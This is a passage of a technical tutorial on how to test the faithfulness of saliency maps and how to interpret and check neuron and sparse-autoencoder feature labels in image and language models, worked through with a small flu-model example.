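Their evidence has limits. They judged example maps by eye and did not score a whole test set. The cue was also easy to find, because it was an entire object filling about half the picture. A method that finds an espresso may still miss a small watermark or a cue nobody suspects. And a network that is right 77% of the time may sometimes have relied on something other than the cue, in which case a map that marks the baboon could be accurate.

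A localization test, as Elisha and colleagues describe it, compares the map with objects that people have outlined. It resembles a planted-cue test, but a poor result can be the fault of the network rather than the map. For example, if a network detects pneumonia from a hospital's watermark, a faithful map would mark the watermark and miss the radiologist's outline completely. In a planted-cue test, the researcher tries to rule this out by making the network depend on a known part of the image.

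### Deleting parts in order of score

The deletion test works on any trained model and needs no special task. A program removes the highest-scoring part of the input, runs the model, removes the next part, and continues until nothing is left. The insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the parts in the same order. If the map has ranked the parts well, the output should fall early during deletion and rise early during insertion. *LAYER* (2025), a study of low back pain, applies both tests to layers of tissue in medical images and summarizes each curve by the area under it. With outputs d₀, d₁, …, d_K, where d₀ is the output before any removal, the deletion area is

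(1/K) Σₖ (dₖ₋₁ + dₖ)/2

A smaller area is better for deletion, and a larger one for insertion.

For the flu patient with both symptoms, the deletion scores are 1, 1 and 0 whether fever or cough is deleted first. The area is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 in both cases, so the test can't distinguish the two rankings. Insertion gives 0, 1 and 1 in either order, and its area is also 0.75. The tie is harmless here because the model treats the symptoms alike. But the test uses only the order of the scores, so a map that gave fever 0.9 and cough 0.1 would do as well as one that gave each 0.5.

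The choice of baseline affects this test too. If the program replaces each symptom with 0.5 instead of 0, the flu score stays at 1 throughout, so neither symptom appears to matter. Elisha and colleagues black out between 10% and 90% of a photograph in steps of 10%. They also tried blurring, noise and other replacements, and report that the trends were consistent. That is reassuring for their photographs and methods, but it doesn't establish that the trends would be consistent for other data.

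A contrastive map, such as one meant to show why a model chose "husky" and not "shih-tzu", needs its own version of the test. Elisha and colleagues track the shih-tzu probability minus the husky probability, which should rise as deletion removes the regions that favoured the husky. A fall in the husky probability alone is not enough, because deletion may have removed features that both breeds share.

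Binder and colleagues ran a deletion test on 1,000 photographs, replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches of each one with blurred copies. Blurring the patches chosen by guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation lowered the output more than blurring those chosen by the plain gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation had done worse than these three gradient methods in the randomization test, so the two tests support nearly opposite conclusions about it. The deletion result is not definitive. Binder and colleagues point out that a partly blurred photograph is an implausible input and that a different replacement would give different measurements.

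### Retraining after deletion

When the output falls after a deletion, the model may have lost evidence it relied on, or it may be reacting to an image unlike any in its training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) addresses this ambiguity with a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The experimenter removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on what remains, and measures its accuracy. This takes a lot of computation because the benchmark repeats the training five times for each method and each level of removal.

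If the retrained network is less accurate, the pixels that the map highlighted held information that the remaining pixels could not replace. If accuracy holds, the highlighted pixels may have been unimportant, or the same information may have been available elsewhere. For example, if nearly every patient with a fever also has a cough, a flu model retrained without fever could be almost as accurate as before, even though the original model responds to fever. Because ROAR tests a new network, its result depends on the information in the data at least as much as on the behaviour of the original model.

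*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on small photographs. Accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed with integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a relative of DeepLIFT). It fell sooner with Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations. The researchers suspected that these two did well because their maps are smooth, so they smoothed the maps from their own method, and its results became similar to those of the other two.

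*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) identifies this as a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and ROAD, a later test that fills removed pixels with values estimated from their neighbours. One likely reason is that scattered pixels are easy to infer from the ones that remain. If the test removes every second pixel of a cat's ear, the rest still show the ear, whereas removing a solid patch takes out the whole ear. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence that integrated gradients had marked the wrong pixels.

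### Perturbing the input

In a stability test, someone makes a small change to the input and compares the maps before and after. A common measure is the largest ratio, over many small changes from x to x′, of the change in the map to the change in the input:

largest ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

E(x) is the map for input x, and the double bars denote the length of a difference. A large ratio usually counts as a failure, because it means two nearly identical inputs have very different explanations.

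But the model may have changed its behaviour between those inputs. Suppose symptoms in the flu model can take values between 0 and 1, and a patient has fever 0.5 and cough 0.49. The flu score is 0.99, and the gradient is 1 for each symptom. If cough rises to 0.51, the score becomes 1 and both gradients drop to 0. The ratio of the change in the map to the change in the input is about 71, which is high even though both maps are exact. A low ratio doesn't show that a method is good either, since a method that gave every input the same map would have a ratio of 0. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a related proof by Fokkema and colleagues about people who want to know what to change to get a different decision. A method whose scores vary smoothly can fail these people near the point where the right advice switches.

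A fairer test makes only changes that leave the model's behaviour the same. Leavitt and Morcos report that many methods failed such a test by Kindermans and colleagues, which changed the inputs but not the predictions. The same problem can occur with the flu model. Suppose a clinic records an absent symptom as 1 and a present one as 2, and an engineer adjusts the hidden neuron to max(0, 3 − fever − cough), so that every patient gets the same flu score as before. The plain gradient for the patient with both symptoms is still 0. But integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros now gives each symptom 1.5 instead of 0.5, because zero no longer means that a symptom is absent. Moving the baseline to 1 for each symptom restores the old scores, but someone who relied on the software's default would get no warning that the baseline was wrong.

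Retraining the model can also change the map. If fever and cough nearly always occur together, two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying mostly on fever and the other mostly on cough. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of the inputs can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts fever first for one model and cough first for the other, a stable ranking gives the same order for both, and a complete ranking doesn't allow ties. The paper's proof is four lines long and has also been checked with proof-verification software. Several reasonable options remain, including declaring a tie between inputs that carry the same information, or giving a faithful ranking for one particular model with a warning that retraining might reverse it.

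### Disagreement between methods and between tests

When two methods give different maps, benchmarks may not settle which one to trust, because the rankings can depend heavily on the choice of measure. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) ranks 17 methods on many measures, and the table below gives the ranks of six methods from one of its comparisons. IROF is a deletion test that removes whole segments of an image at a time.

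| Method | Insertion | Deletion | IROF | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 15 | 9 | 14 | 13 |
| Gradient × input | 8 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Integrated gradients | 5 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Score-CAM | 9 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 12 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 12 | 10 |

All four measures test how the model responds when parts of the input are added or removed, yet integrated gradients ranks 5th for insertion and 14th for deletion. Score-CAM produces smooth maps, so its high ranks on IROF and ROAD are consistent with the bias towards blurry maps. Its middling ranks for insertion and deletion give little reason to call it the most faithful method overall. LIME ranks last for both insertion and deletion, which is harder to dismiss, though its ranks of 12th and 10th on the other two measures are weaker evidence against it.

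The stability rankings vary just as much between measures. Integrated gradients ranks first on two measures and between 11th and 13th on the other four. Grad-CAM ranks first on one of those four but 12th on one of the two where integrated gradients ranks first. A benchmark that reported only one measure could make almost any of these methods look good.

Agreement between methods isn't strong evidence either. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying a common set of axioms, which includes the sum rule, tend to produce similar scores. Two such methods may therefore agree because they share those axioms, in which case the second map adds little independent support to the first.

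### An impossibility theorem for SHAP and integrated gradients

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that scores from a large class of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, cannot reliably show whether raising an input would raise or lower the model's output, or whether the output responds to that input at all. A loan applicant may want to know the first about income, and a doctor may want to know the second about a watermark on an X-ray.

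The theorem has three main premises:

- The method is complete, meaning that it obeys the sum rule, and linear. Linear here means that if a model just adds up separate functions, one for each input, then an input's score depends only on its own function.
- The question is about a limited range around the actual input, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that range.
- The model could be any member of a rich class, which includes functions made of straight pieces outside the range. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

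Two models with a single input can give that input the same score but respond differently when it changes. Suppose the input's baseline is 0 and its actual value is 10. Model A's output equals its input. Model B's output rises by 3 per unit until the input reaches 5, then falls by 1 per unit. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 10 at the actual value, so by the sum rule the input's score must be 10 in both. But if the input rises to 11, model A's output rises to 11 and model B's falls to 9, so a reader can't tell from the score alone which way the output will move. The same is true of models with more inputs because, by linearity, adding separate functions of the other inputs leaves this score unchanged.

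Two models can also get different scores when they behave identically near the actual value. Model C matches model A for inputs of 5 and above but outputs 8 at the baseline, so its score is 2.

Bilodeau and colleagues state a worst-case result for any rule that uses the scores to decide whether a model's output responds to an input. If the rule is guaranteed to detect at least 80% of the models that do respond, then for some model that does not respond it will raise a false alarm at least 80% of the time. Ignoring the scores and answering "yes" at random 80% of the time would do as well. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that increasing the input increases the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

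A worst case may be rare, so they also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the score disagreed with the direction of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five made up of tables of measurements and three of images. They moved one input at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. Predictions based on SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was near chance on images.

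### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not cover plain gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient correctly shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change, but that change may be smaller than any a user cares about. For a linear model, most methods give the right answer for changes of any size.

The theorem also doesn't apply to every use of SHAP and integrated gradients. Their scores still divide up the difference from the baseline correctly in models A and B. A chemist can use that division to see how a predicted activity score splits among a molecule's atoms. But the scores can mislead a chemist who uses them to predict what effect a different atom would have. Yona and Greenfeld defend saliency maps similarly, suggesting that researchers compare methods on a particular task instead of trying to rule a method out altogether.

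The image experiments also leave open whether a saliency map can mark the right region of an image. Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a separate input and tested a sample of ten pixels at a time, but people usually read a heatmap by region. A map could mark the right region even if the scores of its individual pixels predicted nothing. The planted-cue results suggest that maps do mark the right region, but those results come from much easier tasks.

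To find out how a model's output responds to changes in its input, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend altering the input and recording the output. In their example, a watermark appears in ten pixels. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% effect from small changes to those pixels more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so an exhaustive search soon becomes impossible. Someone who suspects a particular watermark can instead cover it, or paste it onto X-rays that lack it, and compare the outputs.

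## Finding out what stimulates a neuron

A saliency map can mark the right part of a photograph without showing what the network detected there. Researchers use signal methods to find out what it detected by examining the activations of its neurons. To study a neuron, they usually record which inputs activate it, make pictures of what it responds to, and then switch it off to see how the output changes. Researchers developed most of these techniques on image networks between 2009 and 2017, and later adapted some to language models.

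### Choosing a unit

In a convolutional network, researchers can study a pattern detector at one position or the detector's whole feature map. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, used whole feature maps for most of their pictures. They also made pictures for class scores, entire layers and combinations of neurons. For example, adding a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics gave a black-and-white mosaic. Even random combinations often looked interpretable to them, though less often than single neurons did. Someone who wants to explain one output can start with the neurons that were most active on the input that produced it.

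### Recording activations

A program runs thousands of inputs through the network and stores the neuron's activation for each one. For a feature map, it can store the highest activation in the grid. It then displays the inputs with the highest stored activations. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) showed the top nine image patches for each feature map, because a single patch can't show how much the pattern that activates the map may vary.

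The strongest examples show only the top of a neuron's activation range. A neuron whose top nine images are all dog faces might respond half as strongly to any brown fur. To find out, you can divide the recorded activations into bands and look at a few random examples from each, including some with an activation of zero. The choice of inputs also matters, because a neuron that responds to snow will look inactive if none of the photographs contain snow.

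*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) presents another option, a tool that shows a network's activations live as it processes a webcam stream. A user can move an object in front of the camera and watch which neurons respond.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* that examples alone may not show what activates a neuron. Perhaps only part of each input caused the activation, and it is hard to tell which part by looking.

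### Tracing an activation back to the image

The feature map shows roughly where the detected feature is in the image. Tjoa and Guan describe a typical map as a very blurred image that is mostly zero, apart from a patch where a person can roughly make out the feature. Laying the enlarged map over the photograph shows where the patch is. The location is less exact in deeper layers, because each activation there depends on a larger area of the image. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) studied a network that takes images 227 pixels wide. An activation in its first layer depends on a square 11 pixels wide, and one in its fifth convolutional layer depends on a square 163 pixels wide.

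Zeiler and Fergus used deconvolution to find the pattern inside that area. Their method runs the network's steps backwards from one activation:

1. Set every other activation in the layer to zero.
2. Undo the pooling. Pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small block, so the program must have recorded where each one was during the forward pass. It puts the values back in those places.
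3. Replace negative values with zero.
4. Apply the layer's pattern detectors in reverse, to get values for the layer below.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the values are pixels.

The result of deconvolution looks like a fragment of the photograph with the pattern that caused the activation emphasized. In one set of nine patches, the foreground objects had little in common, but deconvolution showed that the feature map was responding to the grass behind them.

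Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure is almost the same as calculating the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to each pixel. The two differ only in how they treat negative values. A deconvolution picture is therefore close to a saliency map for a neuron, and it needs the same checks. Zeiler and Fergus made one such check on three photographs by moving a grey square across each one. The feature map's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the structure that deconvolution had shown.

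### Reconstructing the input from a whole layer

Inversion starts from all the activations in a layer and looks for an image that would produce them. It shows what information the layer has kept. If Φ(x) is the list of activations for image x, and Φ₀ is the list recorded for the original photograph, Mahendran and Vedaldi search for the image that minimizes

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

The first term measures how far the activations are from the recorded ones. R(x) penalises images that look unnatural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ a lot, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search begins with random noise and changes the pixels a little at a time.

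Many images can fit the same activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed one photograph five times from the last layer's 1,000 numbers and got five different images with nearly the same activations. A reconstruction of a flamingo from the last layers contained several copies of the bird or its parts, in different places and sizes, so these layers had kept little information about position. When the researchers greatly reduced the penalty, the activations still matched closely, but the images barely resembled photographs. So some of a reconstruction's natural look comes from the penalty rather than the layer.

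*Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) instead trains a second network to turn activations back into images. After training, each reconstruction takes about 5 milliseconds. This network learns from its training images what pictures usually look like, so it may fill in plausible detail that the activations do not contain.

### Activation maximization

Activation maximization creates an input instead of choosing one from a collection. This can separate what activates a neuron from what tends to appear alongside it. If every photograph of a dog in the collection also shows a lead, researchers cannot tell from the photographs which of the two the neuron responds to, but they might be able to tell by using a search that can change any pixel.

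Erhan and colleagues, who named the method, defined it as an optimization problem. Where a(x) is the neuron's activation for input x, the program looks for

x* = the x that makes a(x) largest, subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the input (the square root of the sum of its squared values), and ρ is a fixed number. Without this constraint, a program could often raise the activation indefinitely by making the pixels more extreme.

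The program starts with random pixels and calculates the gradient of the activation with respect to each one. It changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, rescales the image to the average length of real examples, and repeats until the activation stops rising. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Simonyan and colleagues did this for class scores, with a penalty on the image's length in place of the constraint. If S(x) is the class score, they maximized

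S(x) − λ‖x‖²

In large image networks, limiting the length is not enough. Olah and colleagues found that the search ends in noise and fine, meaningless patterns that activate the neuron strongly but never occur in photographs. They do not fully understand the cause, but part of it seems to be that pooling and detectors that skip positions create checkerboard patterns in the gradients. The search therefore needs regularization, meaning some extra pressure towards natural images. They describe three families of methods:

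- *Penalizing fine detail.* The program penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image after each step. This removes noise but also weakens real edges.
- *Random transformations.* The program shifts, rotates or resizes the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes in size of up to 5%.
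- *A learned model of images.* The program searches only among pictures that another network can generate. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* uses this approach and reports images that look almost real.

Stronger regularization makes the pictures more realistic, but it also makes it harder to tell which features came from the neuron and which came from the regularization. For example, the ears in a realistic picture of a dog may come from a generator network that has learned that dogs have ears, rather than from the neuron.

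A single picture can also mislead. Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starting points for each neuron and were surprised that most of them led to roughly the same pattern. But their networks had learned from handwritten digits and from patches of photographs 12 pixels wide. In a much larger network, Olah and colleagues searched for a set of pictures, adding a term that rewards differences between them. One neuron's original picture suggested the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes and downward curves. The varied set included pictures without eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset that activated the neuron supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. However, the extra term can itself add irrelevant details because it pushes the pictures to differ.

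### What early and late layers show

Zeiler and Fergus examined layers 2 to 5 of an eight-layer network. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to text and to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 contained feature maps for dogs' faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in various poses. *Feature Visualization* (2017), Google Research's blog post introducing the article by Olah and colleagues, describes a similar order in a larger network, GoogLeNet, from edges to textures, patterns and parts of objects.

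A late neuron may respond to a dog in any pose, but the layer as a whole can still contain much information about the particular photograph. Using inversion, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that every convolutional layer kept enough information for a recognizable reconstruction, though the reconstructions became fuzzier with each layer. Only the layers after the convolutional ones produced mixtures of parts that were similar to the original but not the same.

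Zeiler and Fergus also used their pictures to improve a network's design. In an earlier, well-known network, the first layer had almost no detectors for patterns of medium fineness, and the second layer contained artefacts caused by detectors that moved four pixels at a time. When Zeiler and Fergus made the detectors smaller and moved them two pixels at a time, the network classified images more accurately.

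### Ablation

A neuron can respond strongly to something that has little influence on the output. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, the most active feature map in layer 5 responded to text on the side of a car. But the probability of the correct class fell most when the grey square covered a wheel.

Ablation tests the neuron's influence directly. A program runs the network normally, runs it again with the neuron's activation set to zero, and compares the outputs. It repeats this over many inputs to find out which outputs depend on the neuron. For neurons that are rarely at zero, it is often better to set the activation to its average value, because the later layers rarely receive a zero from them. A small change in the output does not prove that the neuron does nothing, because the network may work almost as well without it if another neuron does the same job.

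### The flu model's hidden neuron

The flu model is small enough to show what each procedure contributes. Its hidden neuron has activation h = max(0, 1 − fever − cough), and its flu score is 1 − h.

Recording the neuron's activation for the four patients gives 1 for the patient with no symptoms and 0 for the other three. A clinic with records only of people with symptoms would get 0 for everyone and might conclude that the neuron was useless.

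*Inversion.* An activation of 1 identifies the patient with no symptoms, but an activation of 0 fits all three of the others, so we can't tell which one it came from. With a small penalty on the length of the input, the search would settle near 0.5 for each symptom, which matches none of the four patients.

*Activation maximization.* Suppose each symptom can take any value from 0 to 1, and the search starts at fever 0.3 and cough 0.4. The gradient of h is −1 for each symptom, so every step lowers both until they reach 0, where h has its maximum of 1. So the neuron is most active for a patient with no symptoms.

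Without the limits, the search continues into negative values and never stops. At −10 for each symptom, h is 21 and the flu score is −20, both meaningless. A penalty stops the search, but maximizing h − (fever² + cough²) gives −0.5 for each symptom, which no patient can have. This example needs the limits, though Erhan and colleagues got worse pictures of handwritten digits when they kept pixels between 0 and 1.

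The starting point also matters, because the gradient of h is 0 for the patient with both symptoms and a search that starts there cannot move. Erhan and colleagues maximized the sum inside the neuron, before the neuron applies its last function. For this neuron that sum is 1 − fever − cough, and its gradient is nonzero everywhere.

Ablating h by setting it to 0 gives every patient a flu score of 1. Only the healthy patient's score changes, from 0 to 1. Setting h instead to its average over the four patients, 0.25, gives everyone a score of 0.75, so the size of the effect depends on the replacement value.

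*Reading the output weight.* The neuron's weight on the output is −1, so each unit of activation lowers the flu score by one. The neuron therefore lowers the score when it detects the absence of symptoms. In a deep network, a neuron usually affects the output through many later neurons, so no single weight shows its full effect. Instead, the gradient of the output with respect to the neuron's activation can be used to measure the effect of small changes, and ablation the effect of large ones.

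### Text that activates a neuron

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has an activation for every token. A program runs a large collection of text through the model and displays the passages where a neuron's activation is highest, usually with the active tokens shaded. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes examples from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of language models. Each example is 17 tokens long and centred on the token with the strongest activation. In models that write text from left to right, a neuron's activation for a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the words that follow can't be the cause. Activation maximization is harder with text than with images because tokens come from a fixed list, so a program can't change a token by small amounts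 as it can a pixel.

The passages that activate a neuron most strongly do not always share an obvious theme. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Image networks also contain such polysemantic neurons. Olah and colleagues found one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

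### Sparse autoencoder features

Because of polysemantic neurons, many researchers now study combinations of neurons instead. One possible reason for the mixtures is that a network represents more things than it has neurons, by giving each thing its own combination of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that tries to find these combinations, which researchers call features. For a layer with activations x, Bricken and colleagues calculate

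fᵢ = max(0, [W(x − b) + c]ᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, and dᵢ is a list of numbers that gives the feature's combination of neurons. The autoencoder learns W, b, c and every dᵢ from a large number of recorded activations. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term keeps the rebuilt activations x̂ close to the real ones. The second penalises using many features at once. Each dᵢ has length 1, so training can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking a feature's activation and lengthening dᵢ to compensate.

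Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, and b is zero. Two features, one for each neuron, would rebuild these exactly, with feature activations that add up to 7. A single feature with the combination (0.6, 0.8) would also rebuild them exactly, with an activation of 5. The penalty is lower for the single feature, so training tends to give this pattern its own feature if the pattern is common.

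Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations. During training, some features stopped activating on any text, so the program periodically reset them. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, mostly used a newer type of autoencoder, which limits the number of active features instead of penalizing their activations.

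You can study a feature with the same procedures as a neuron. A program records fᵢ over many texts to find the ones that activate the feature most strongly, and it ablates the feature by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the layer's activations. Researchers dispute whether features are more meaningful than neurons. Van der Ben and colleagues cite evidence that two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features.

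### Labels written by another model

Nobody can read the examples for hundreds of thousands of units. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe it, the explaining model receives tokens together with the neuron's activations and writes a short description of what activates the neuron. A model then receives only this label and some text, and predicts the activation for each token. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predictions p, where ā and p̄ are their averages:

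r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Suppose a neuron's activations for the words "my old cat likes sofas" are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. A model given the label "pets" might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.97 with the activations. A model given the label "words about age" might predict 10 for "old" and 0 for the rest, which has a correlation of −0.32. Doubling all the predictions would not change either score, because correlation measures the pattern and not the scale.

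OpenAI published GPT-4's labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. More than 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and they were worse than labels written by people. Asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its labels raised the scores. Even a label with a high score describes only a correlation and may fail on unusual text.

Researchers now mostly use the same approach on sparse autoencoder features. Van der Ben and colleagues say that most evaluations of these features are based on it, and they compare four ways of scoring a label.

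| Test | What the scoring model receives besides the label | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A text | A predicted activation for every token |
| Detection | Several texts | Which texts should activate the feature |
| Fuzzing | A text with some tokens marked | Whether the marked tokens fit the label |
| Purity | A text | A rating of 0, 1 or 2 |

The purity test then checks whether the feature's high activations occur on the texts with high ratings. *DLM-Scope* (2026) gives an example of detection. The scoring model reads a one-sentence label and a numbered list of texts, then returns the numbers of the texts that should activate the feature at least once. Detection and fuzzing scores are often the average of the accuracy on activating texts and the accuracy on non-activating texts, so a model that always answers "yes" gets 0.5. These scores need careful interpretation because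 van der Ben and colleagues found that they vary with the choice of text, and Chen found that simple rules can score well without using the label.

Labelling has also become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. For image models, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the existing approach as showing the explaining model the images that most strongly activate a feature.

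Most of these labels cover only what activates a unit. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might make a capital letter more likely in the next word, or it might help the model count sentences, and the label "full stops" would fit both. *ADAG* (2026) uses one prompt to label the text that activates a neuron and another to label the continuations the neuron contributes to. For the flu neuron, the two labels would be "no symptoms" and "lowers the flu score".

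## Checking what a neuron is said to detect

A label can fit every example shown and still be wrong about the neuron. The label "pets" implies that the neuron will activate on unseen texts about pets and stay inactive on everything else. It may also suggest how the neuron affects the output, for instance by making the word "dog" more likely. These predictions need separate tests because a label can pass one and fail another. Since October 2026, researchers have also publicly debated whether most neurons have a single meaning that a label could capture.

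### Predicting activation on new inputs

A neuron's label needs to be tested on inputs that weren't used to write it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does this for 100 random neurons from a language model that keeps only its strongest activations. GPT-4o-mini describes the passages that activate a neuron most strongly. It then receives 20 new passages, 10 that activate the neuron and 10 that don't, and sorts them using only its description. On average it sorted 87% correctly, a relative increase of 43% over its score for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. This implies a score of about 61% for the ordinary model, compared with 50% for guessing.

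Testing labels on equal numbers of passages that do and don't activate a neuron makes the labels of rarely active neurons look more accurate than they are. Suppose a neuron activates on 100 of 10,000 passages, and its label correctly sorts 90% of the passages that activate it and 90% of those that don't. The label fits 90 of the 100 activating passages, but also 990 of the 9,900 others. Only 90 of the 1,080 passages that fit the label, or 8%, activate the neuron. It is therefore better to report both recall, the share of activating passages that fit the label (here 90%), and precision, the share of passages fitting the label that activate the neuron (here 8%). A label that is too broad, such as "animals" for a neuron that responds to cats, has low precision, while one that is too narrow, such as "Siamese cats", has low recall.

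The choice of inactive passages also matters. If a neuron's label is "Colorado", almost any reader of the label can tell that a random passage about cooking won't activate the neuron. Passages about Utah or skiing are a harder and more informative test.

Many labels do much worse on new data. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that 79% of a random sample of sparse autoencoder neurons got a rule, but only 26% passed a test on held-out data. A rule usually described only the core of what activated the neuron.

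In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. By this standard, which is stricter than correlation, even the highest-scoring labels had high error rates.

A label can also be right about one collection of texts and wrong about another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion" in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). When they looked up the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, those from one dataset often shared a clear theme, but those from another could share a different one. This happens partly because any dataset covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. A neuron that responds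 to lists of proper names might seem to detect football teams in sports news and chemical companies in business news. A label should therefore come with the name of the dataset it is based on, and should be tested on at least one other.

### Moderate activations

People usually write labels from a neuron's strongest examples, so they could miss a second meaning that appears at lower activations. *Curve Detectors*, a study of neurons in an image network, checked for this by classifying images at different levels of activation. Images that weakly activated the neurons contained edges and angles, which are similar to curves. The study concludes that any second meaning would have to be rare.

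The flu model's hidden neuron has an activation of max(0, 1 − fever − cough). If each symptom is either present (1) or absent (0), only a patient with neither symptom activates the neuron, so the label "no symptoms" is correct. If symptoms can be mild, a patient with a fever of 0.5 and no cough also activates it, with a value of 0.5. "No symptoms" is wrong about this patient, so the label needs to change to "few or mild symptoms", which describes every patient who activates the neuron.

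How much the weak activations matter depends on what the label is for. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by researchers at Goodfire, a company that develops ways to interpret AI models. They set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero each time the model ran, and its average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A label that holds only for strong activations may therefore cover most of a neuron's influence. But removing weak activations would hardly change the average error even if they were essential to some behaviour that occurs in one text in 10,000.

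### Changing the activation

A label that predicts a neuron's activation perfectly may still mislead people about how the neuron affects the output. Someone who thought the flu neuron detected flu would expect a higher activation to raise the flu score. But for the patient with both symptoms, forcing the activation from 0 up to 1 lowers the score from 1 to 0. Forcing a neuron's activation up in this way is called stimulation. It is the reverse of ablation, and it is especially useful when a neuron is inactive on the given input, because ablating it would change nothing.

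*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with published weights. One of its neurons makes "John" more likely both when the text should continue with the name of the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it should continue with the name of the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic label, which describes when it activates, does not mention John.

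Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4's labels by intervening on the neurons. If a neuron represents a concept, changing its activation should change how the model handles that concept. For the neurons with the most confident labels, the interventions had little or no such effect. Those labels described poorly what the neurons did, though some may still have been accurate about when the neurons activated.

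Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron's activations, substituted the activations that a judge model predicted from the neuron's description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. For strong activations, the predictions repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This is a better test than correlation because it gives most weight to the errors that affect the model most.

Groups of neurons need a further test. Ablation shows whether a group is necessary, but not whether it is enough on its own. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) therefore also does the opposite, keeping the group and ablating the other neurons in the same layers. To measure the change, it compares the probabilities p of each possible next token before the intervention with the probabilities q afterwards, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

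D = Σ p log(p/q)

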